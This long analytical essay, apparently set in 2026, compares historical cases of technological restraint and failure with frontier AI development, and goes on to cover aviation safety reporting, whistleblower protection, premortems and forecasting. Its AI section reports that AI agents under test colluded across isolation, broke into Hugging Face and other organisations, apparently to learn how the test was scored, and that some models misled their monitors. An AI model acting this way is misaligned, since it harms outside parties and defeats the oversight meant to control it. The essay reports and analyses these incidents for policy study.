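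Restraint was most secure where the people deciding had little to lose by stopping. This is consistent with the disasters, where the people who would have had to stop usually had more to lose. Visible harm seems less important, since biologists paused their research without any, though it may be needed to get a large industry to act. Verification matters most when one side would gain by cheating. The United States gave up biological weapons without it, but its absence meant that nobody could hold the Soviet Union to its promise.

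Leaded petrol shared most of the conditions that made CFCs controllable. It had few producers and known substitutes, and anyone could test the fuel. Yet American regulators did not begin cutting lead in petrol until the 1970s, the same decade in which they banned CFC sprays. One possible explanation is that the lead industry controlled most of the research for decades, while university chemists and a government survey found the evidence against CFCs. Another is that regulators acted on both in the 1970s because effective environmental agencies existed by then. Comparing the two cases cannot separate these explanations.

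A handful of cases can't show which conditions matter. Six conditions that are each either favourable or unfavourable can combine in 64 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. A condition can also match the outcomes by chance. If a researcher compares three successes with three failures on six conditions that have no effect, and each condition is independently favourable half the time, there is a 17% chance that at least one will separate the successes from the failures perfectly. With twenty such conditions, the chance is 47%.

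The choice of cases also adds bias. People remember the Montreal Protocol and Asilomar because they were dramatic, while a company that quietly drops a dangerous product leaves little record. The contrast between spray cans and refrigerators is better evidence than anything in the table, because the chemical, the country and the decade were the same for both. Researchers could look for more pairs in which the same authorities faced the same hazard in two products and restricted only one.

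## AI development, a case whose outcome is unknown

Scientists had little to lose by giving up mirror organisms because nobody had made one. Frontier AI developers have much more to lose by stopping. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, compete for a market worth many billions of dollars, although the heads of both companies warn that people could lose control of the technology. Because nobody knows how this will end, hindsight cannot distort a judgement made in early December 2026, but the judgement cannot yet be checked against the outcome.

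In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI companies already show the four mechanisms the researchers had identified in *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight. They think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing were, because the companies are young, show all four mechanisms at once and build systems harder to inspect than an O-ring. They accept that "consistency is not proof", but they also call the present the "pre-disaster period", which assumes that a disaster will follow.

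Their argument is weaker because healthy organisations often show these mechanisms too. Almost any company with competitors is under pressure to produce, and most have had some success that could make them complacent. Suppose 10% of organisations are heading for disaster, and all four mechanisms are present in 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Finding all four in a company would then raise the probability that it is heading for disaster only from 10% to 14%. How the mechanisms have affected particular decisions matters more than whether they are present.

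### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models. (An agent is an AI program that works through a long task with little supervision.) Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day.

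On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a research group that tests AI models, published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

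This resembles what Perrow called a complex system, in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned. But ordinary mismanagement may explain as much here, as it may for the accident at Three Mile Island. The agents sent each other 70,000 messages, and staff could have noticed one if they had been watching for them. OpenAI didn't identify its agents until a week after the attack ended, when the victim had already made the intrusion public.

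Other companies then reported break-ins during their own tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of them, and Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's went back to April:

| Company | When the break-ins happened | When the company disclosed them | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
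| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Google | May | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* made an inquiry |

Meta also said in August that one of its models had broken into another company, and blamed a misconfigured test run by an outside security firm.

Anthropic's review shows why a record with no known incidents can give false assurance. Staff found that the company's models had broken into three organisations. If each break-in came from a single test run, the rate was 1 in 47,000, and someone who checked 10,000 runs would have had an 81% chance of finding no break-ins. Anthropic reviewed uneventful runs as well as suspicious ones, which NASA's managers failed to do with their flight data before the *Challenger* disaster.

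Of the four mechanisms, false assurance has the least direct evidence. Proving it would require documents in which staff cited earlier uneventful tests as a reason to relax their precautions, as NASA staff did when they reviewed damaged seals. Barkett and colleagues cite no such documents. They say companies treat good benchmark scores and trouble-free releases as evidence of safety, which is a plausible but much more general claim.

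### Competition and the dropped promise

The evidence for pressure to produce is better, because the companies describe the pressure themselves. Anthropic used to promise to pause development of a model if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

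A serious argument for the change is that a unilateral pause could leave the most dangerous technology with the least careful company. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that stays safe alone tends to lose to a less careful one. A promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep would also have protected nobody. Under the new policy, the company also began publishing safety plans and risk reports.

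In the same model, a narrow lead is especially dangerous when everyone knows about it. This suggests a problem with the new condition, because Anthropic gave up its promise for exactly those circumstances. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar provision as a relaxation of commitments. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards.

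The pressure continued, though the companies did not always yield to it. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes a warning to investors in Anthropic's October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

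### Who knew and who could object

On the night before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers' doubts never reached the officials who made the final decision. Barkett and colleagues suspect that AI companies block warnings in a similar way, and point to safety researchers who have resigned and complained publicly that their companies put products first.

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, employees also told Axios that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

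These accounts are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Both chief executives repeat the basic warning in public, so the disagreement seems to be about how bad the danger is and what to do about it. In one case, KTVU reports, OpenAI halted the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its researchers had raised safety concerns. At Thiokol, by contrast, managers overruled the engineers who objected before a launch.

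Information flows less well from the companies to everyone else. Google disclosed its break-ins about four months after they happened, and only after a newspaper asked. Inside the companies, the models themselves may be a newer obstacle. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays the claim that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. NASA's engineers had trouble interpreting a burned O-ring even though the part could not misreport its own condition.

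### Calls to slow down and the president's refusal

Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies, which write and enforce their own safety rules, with Boeing, whose employees certified its aircraft for the government. The comparison understates the difference, because the Federal Aviation Administration could ground an aircraft and chose to delegate its work, whereas no American agency had equivalent authority to block a new AI model. The United States had little oversight of AI to begin with, so "erosion" is the wrong word for the American case.

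On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), but President Donald Trump did not. By 14 September, Axios had reported that Trump rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a strong, smart president. The Associated Press reported that he vowed later that month never to "stifle" the technology.

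On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but the agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

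The president's position may not be an institutional failure. If the danger is small, slowing down would delay useful medicines and perhaps let China take the lead. Amodei shares part of this view. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. The case for calling the refusal a failure is that a modest precaution, such as compulsory outside testing, would impose little burden if several leading developers already accept it.

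A company's support for restraint may also serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it proposed slowing down. A leading company loses less than its rivals if everyone has to slow down. That is a reason to distrust the rules a company proposes, but its warning may still be true.

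On 30 November Anthropic's Amodei proposed federal legislation that would, among other things, let regulators stop dangerous models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law could ensure widespread compliance. A few hours later OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI's statement mentioned neither laws nor government action. At the beginning of December the two companies had not agreed on who should decide, though both thought they should not each decide alone.

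### The case that the companies are correcting themselves

The same months also allow a more favourable account. Within seven weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had announced that it was responsible, paused some training and published a detailed report alongside an outside group's findings. By contrast, the makers of leaded petrol controlled most of the research on its dangers for decades, and when anthrax leaked from a weapons plant, the Soviet government blamed the outbreak on bad meat. Barkett and colleagues accept that people working on AI safety are far more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

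Four decisions from 2026 allow a first, rough use of their test for telling learning from drift, which is whether a company's rules follow new safety evidence or its competitors' moves:

| Decision | Apparent reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Rivals might get ahead | Looser |
| August: OpenAI pauses some training | The intrusion, and signs that a new model had dangerous hacking abilities | Stricter |
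| September: OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns | Stricter |
| November: Anthropic delays its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident, by its own account | Stricter |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the company's reasons for the August decision, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI said that a further pause in September, covering the training and testing of its most capable models, came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

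Three of the four decisions made precautions stricter, which is better than I would expect from companies that were drifting. But if each decision had been equally likely to go either way, there would still have been a 31% chance of at least three being stricter. The decisions also differ in importance. Anthropic removed a standing promise in February, whereas each pause was a one-off decision that the company could reverse at any time. OpenAI announced more powerful models in the months after its September pause.

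Withholding a model from customers also protects people less than it seems to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so withholding would not have prevented the intrusion. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's delay is the hardest of these decisions to check. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new model to research the next one's capabilities. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see when training begins. But it accepts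 that the schedule did change, because the October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements to investors carry legal penalties. Anthropic has continued smaller experiments, and it released new models three weeks before it announced the delay.

Amodei argues that such examples create a "race to the top", because applicants and customers reward responsible companies and rivals then copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Both effects probably exist, and the events of 2026 do not show which is larger.

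Unlike these voluntary measures, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that independent oversight is weakening everywhere. However, four months is too short a time to show whether the Commission will use its powers against a large developer.

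### What a 14% risk from governance failure means

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of these dangers from 272 experts, surveyed in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise their own (the Delphi method). Their estimates for two of the 24 risks, competitive dynamics and governance failure, were 14–17%, with competitive dynamics at 16.6% and governance failure presumably at about 14%.

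The experts were asked how much harm would result from regulation and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The 14% is the average share they gave to "catastrophic", not the probability that governance will fail. It covers the five years to September 2030 and assumes that governments and companies keep their existing practices but add no new precautions against AI risks.

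"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is far below human extinction. Hurricane Katrina exceeded it, with about $125 billion of damage. The 14% average could mean that everyone said 14%, or that one expert in seven was certain and the rest said zero. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic harm.

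The experts may also have been unusually worried. Many had volunteered, they rated only risks in their own fields, and they had no record of accurate forecasting. Their 24 estimates cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap heavily. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would mean at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years if those risks were independent, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion.

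When the surveyed experts imagined practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. They also thought that AI's users and the wider public were the most exposed to harm, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing it. If they are right, much of the danger is an externality, and fairly cheap measures could reduce it, though the experts were not asked which measures would work.

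### Whether nuclear comparisons help

People compare AI with both nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. The reactor comparison is mainly about preventing accidents. Tom's Hardware mentions a former OpenAI safety employee who wants the industry to bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. But Barkett and colleagues concede that accident theory grew out of physical systems, where engineers can measure the damage and reconstruct its causes. In an AI model, it is often unclear whether a strange result is a warning or normal behaviour. Mengesha adds that nuclear regulators share a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, while harm from AI can spread from one field to another and fit no category well.

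The comparison with bombs is about rivalry between states, and it has different weaknesses. A bomb has almost no peaceful use, whereas millions of people use AI every day, so restricting AI means giving up much more. The American plan of 1946 relied on controlling uranium, which is scarce and has to be mined, but anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it. The nearest equivalent to a uranium mine is the large data centre needed to train the most capable models. Such data centres are hard to hide, but running a finished model takes far less equipment.

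Others object that AI is not dangerous enough for either comparison. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells the chips those models run on, said that the companies should shut down if their models proved unsafe, but called the current fears a distraction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more developed argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They also argue that treating it like a weapon and confining it to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

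The July intrusion doesn't refute them, since human criminals break into companies too. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who claims AI could cause extinction has to explain how a first failure would spread, why nobody could stop it, and why no survivors could recover, and has to support each step separately. The intrusion is good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents for a time. It provides little evidence about the later steps, and people did stop it.

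Much of the case for better safety practices holds despite these objections, because an organisation can drift towards an accident of any size. Doubts about extinction matter more when a government is considering an expensive restriction. Germany's reactor closures show that dread of a technology can also lead to a serious mistake.

### Signs of drift and signs of correction

The number of reported incidents will be a poor guide to whether companies are learning. It may rise because companies are looking harder or because their models are getting more dangerous, and it may fall because engineers have fixed the problem or because staff have stopped reporting it. Who finds each incident and how soon the public hears about it would be more informative. If companies find most incidents before a victim or a journalist does, and disclose them within days, they are probably learning. Another incident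 kept quiet for four months, until a newspaper asked about it, would suggest they are not.

Anthropic's plans for January offer an early test. Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if its progress on security is unsatisfactory. Extending it while a rival released a stronger model would be good evidence of correction, because it would be expensive. Starting on time would show little unless Anthropic had published its criteria and let an outsider check them. Starting early in response to a rival would be strong evidence of drift.

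Outside evaluators would be a real check if they published findings that a company disliked and the company then changed its plans. If they only ever confirmed decisions already made, or lost access after a critical report, the arrangement would resemble Boeing's supervision of its own certification. The same test applies to the auditors promised in the White House accord, and to the European Commission when it first has reason to fine a major developer.

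The most telling evidence would come from tracking every change to the companies' safety rules over several years, including unannounced ones. Researchers could record what new safety evidence had appeared before each change and which competitors had just moved ahead. They would need to define "loosening" in advance, because a company that replaces a firm rule with a longer, more detailed one can plausibly describe the change as either loosening or tightening.

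## Institutions meant to find and report danger

Nobody can track an organisation's incidents unless the people who see them report them. But a pilot who admits a mistake may lose a licence, and an engineer who objects to a launch may miss a promotion. Civil aviation has worked on this problem for half a century. Barkett and colleagues recommend two of its institutions, a confidential reporting system and an independent accident investigator, as models for AI.

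### Confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The United crew told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

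The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a safety reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the recipient because it could also punish pilots. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, with FAA funding, and reports came in. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System also protected people from penalties, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that protection and how much from having a neutral recipient.

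Someone who unintentionally breaks a flying rule has ten days to send NASA a report, which the FAA may not use against them. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence unless it has found them in violation of the rules in the previous five years. Aircraft accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no protection.

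Two specialists read each report within three days. NASA mails the slip with the sender's name back to the sender as proof of filing, keeps no record of who sent the report, and removes identifying details from the text. If a hazard seems to need action, staff alert whoever can fix it. Researchers and airlines can search many of the reports in a public database. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, about one alert for every 280 reports. The programme's director said in 2012 that it had never revealed a reporter's identity, according to NBAA, a business aviation association.

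*ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not check whether the reports are true, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. A rise in reports therefore can't show that flying has become more dangerous. Airline pilots sent 53% of the reports in February 2026 and mechanics only 3%, so the system may easily miss a hazard that only mechanics see. Hooey stresses that it is not a whistleblowing system. It is good at collecting reports of honest mistakes, but a Boeing engineer worried about a manager's decision would have needed another way to report the concern.

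### Independent investigation and the Washington collision

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to investigate its own decisions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) avoids this conflict because Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The NTSB investigates all civil aviation accidents in the United States, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps its work separate from disputes about who should pay.

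The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a midair collision tested its independence and influence. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Trump administration focused on the helicopter crew's mistakes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. The board, although also a federal agency, put most of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration for placing a helicopter route across the approach to a runway. The route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and landing aircraft.

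People had warned the FAA for years before the midair collision near Washington, DC. The Associated Press's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) mentions a very similar near miss in 2013 and says the FAA denied a regional supervisor's request in 2023 to reduce traffic. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* recounts that a working group set up after a near miss had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. Malay Mail's *US safety board* (2026), a Reuters report, reports 15,200 incidents since 2021 in which airliners and helicopters came too close near the airport, 85 of them close calls. FAA staff had the data they needed but did not analyse them properly or act on them.

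After the crash, the FAA separated helicopters from airliners around the airport and reduced hourly landings. The NTSB made more than 30 further recommendations to the FAA. In September 2026, the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including its response on requiring equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). That equipment could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA may have had good reasons for some of its responses, because it has to consider what a rule would cost and the NTSB does not. But in November the National Academies, which advise the government on science, also warned of continuing risks at the airport (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

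### How much of aviation's safety they explain

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold improvement roughly coincides with the years in which the American reporting system has operated, but over the same period airlines also bought more reliable engines, trained pilots in simulators and installed devices that warn of high ground. Flying had already become much safer in the 1960s, before the system existed.

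Even a single rule is hard to credit to one institution. Since 1981 the FAA has banned unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during take-off and landing. NASA says its reports contributed a great deal to this rule, but the NTSB had also criticised idle talk among pilots after a crash at Charlotte in 1974. Nobody can know whether the FAA would have made the rule with only one of these sources. NASA says the number of accidents its system has prevented is also unknowable.

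Private flying offers a rough comparison. American private pilots can send reports to the same system, and the NTSB investigates their crashes too. Yet they still have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flying hours, a far higher rate than airlines have, and their record has improved much more slowly. Part of the gap exists because private pilots are often less experienced and fly simpler aircraft. Another cause is probably that an airline can make all its pilots retrain after an accident, while a private owner can ignore the report. I think reporting and investigation account for a substantial part of the airlines' improvement, because so many changes began with a documented incident, but no study supports a specific percentage.

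### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

An organisation can also look for danger by having someone argue against its plans. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups whose members really disagreed made better choices. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know whether an appointed devil's advocate would have the same effect. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

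In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to give an injured person. The participants all favoured a low award, and the messages they received were scripted. Some participants faced a member who argued for a high award and seemed to mean it. Others read the same arguments from a member the experimenter had openly asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

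In the second experiment, which used a management problem, one advocate was assigned to argue a position that everyone knew she believed, but even this did not help. People produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they faced a dissenter who had not been given the role. Nemeth suggests that people do not take a role-player seriously because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

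The scripts make these experiments convincing about the effect of the role itself, but Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, and more of either may not lead to a better decision. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reported a similar result with more realistic participants. In its experiment with 201 employees and managers, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

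Other researchers have found that having a devil's advocate works better than having no dissent at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups with an advocate had outperformed groups that relied on expert advice without conflict. Devil's advocacy and genuine disagreement can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups became less likely to keep putting money into a losing option when their members disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

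Managers can choose people who already disagree, but they cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely. In a book passage reprinted as Business Standard's *Book Extract*, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie point out that someone appointed to argue the opposing side has little to gain by arguing it forcefully. They recommend giving roles to experts with different knowledge.

### Red teams and premortems

A red team has more reason to look for weaknesses in a plan, because its task is to defeat it. In 2002 the US military held a large war game, Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side and used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American ships in the simulation. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the exercise, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. Van Riper gave up his command because he thought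 they had fixed the result. Unlike a debate, a red team can show that a particular attack works, but it can't show that a plan is safe, because the next attacker may think of something else.

In a premortem, the leader tells a team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Each member works alone to write down reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Because raising doubts is part of the job, members can do it without seeming disloyal.

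Collins finds in *The premortem* that research on the method is thin. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized it, cited a 1989 study as evidence that the method improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for an outcome by 30%. But the study found that people gave about 30% more reasons, and it did not check whether those reasons were good.

In the best test of premortems that Collins describes, Gallop and Bischoff had 101 experienced programme managers and engineers review a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. A panel of senior academics judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both original and plausible. These teams were also better at finding the risks that had come as a surprise in the real project on which the exercise was based. In another study, *Improving Planning*, teams of army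 cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises when using premortems than when using the standard military method. The same work compared premortems with imagining the worst case. Participants gave more reasons with a premortem in one experiment, but there was no significant difference in another.

A premortem can also make people too cautious. In an experiment with 178 students, imagining failure lowered confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps only if the plan deserved it, and the students assessed just one plan. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that news of one may leak and weaken support for a policy. They therefore held theirs quietly and kept no written record. Secrecy may make people more candid, but it leaves a later inquiry with no written evidence of what they foresaw.

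### Protection for whistleblowers

Some FAA employees would not speak on the record to investigators of the Washington collision because they feared retaliation. Others said managers had discouraged reports that made their facility "look bad". Laws that forbid employers from punishing whistleblowers are meant to remove the fear of retaliation. Most of the evidence on whether these laws work concerns financial fraud.

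Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given very different duties. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned such retaliation at publicly traded companies, but the researchers saw no rise in the share of frauds that employees exposed. One reason may be that the protection was weak in practice. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that only 3.6% of the employees who complained under the law in its first three years won at the first stage.

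Financial rewards seem to have a larger effect. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But health care differs from other industries in many ways, and when someone warns of a disaster that has not happened, there is no recovered money to share.

Stronger protection for people who report danger can also make reports less reliable. In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider found that protection encouraged false accusations as well as true ones, partly because employees who expected to lose their jobs could file a complaint to protect themselves from dismissal. Investigators then had less reason to trust any single report. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of frontier AI developers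 who report a danger of catastrophe. It is too early to know whether the law has increased reporting.

### Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Decision-makers need to know how likely a danger is, as well as what people have seen or suspect, which they can learn from reports and dissent. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. The organisers scored every forecast, and lower scores were better. In the simplest version of the score, a person who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

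The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. Each year, less than an hour of training in probability improved its volunteers' scores by 6–11% compared with untrained volunteers. The project also put its most accurate 2% of volunteers, called superforecasters, into teams, and they stayed well ahead in later years. In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%, and concluded that much of the gap came from a better way of combining the forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well, even though the amateurs had no secret information.

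In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone with a better estimate can profit by correcting the price. A comparison within the tournaments found that markets were more accurate than a simple average of people's forecasts, but less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

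Prediction markets work badly for rare, distant disasters. Suppose the market price implies a 1% chance of a disaster within ten years, and a trader knows the chance is 0.1%. The trader could almost certainly earn one cent by buying a 99-cent contract that pays $1 after ten years if there is no disaster. The same 99 cents would earn about 48 cents in a bank at 4% interest, so the trader has no reason to correct the price. Markets also can't reward people who correctly bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect.

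### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this problem in 2022 by having experts and superforecasters forecast the same disasters and argue about them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants earned rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

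The AI experts and superforecasters barely moved towards each other. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more about an AI catastrophe. The worried group put the probability of one at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap.

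By 2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. Some of the forecasts in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* were far off:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Results on four measures of AI progress, average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
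| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in every row, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The people who scored well also didn't tend toward any one view about extinction, so their scores don't help settle that argument.

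A larger difference in scores might not have settled it either. Suppose there were 38 independent dangers, each as likely as AI extinction, and none of them occurred. The chance of that would be 31% if the experts' estimate of 3% were right, and 87% if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% were right, so the evidence would favour the superforecasters by less than three to one. In reality there is only one such danger to observe, and if it occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

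Forecasting skill may not carry over from common events to unprecedented ones. Superforecasters often begin by asking how often similar events have happened, but people disagree about what counts as similar to the first event of its kind. Someone who always predicts that things will stay much the same can build an excellent record before the first catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments are therefore most useful for questions that will have answers soon, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test next year. A government can also use them to learn which advisers are overconfident.

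### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Good forecasts don't help if nobody uses them. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed American national security officials to find out why the intelligence agencies had not regularly included crowd forecasts in their reports. The reasons included bureaucratic politics and decision-makers who had little interest in probabilities.

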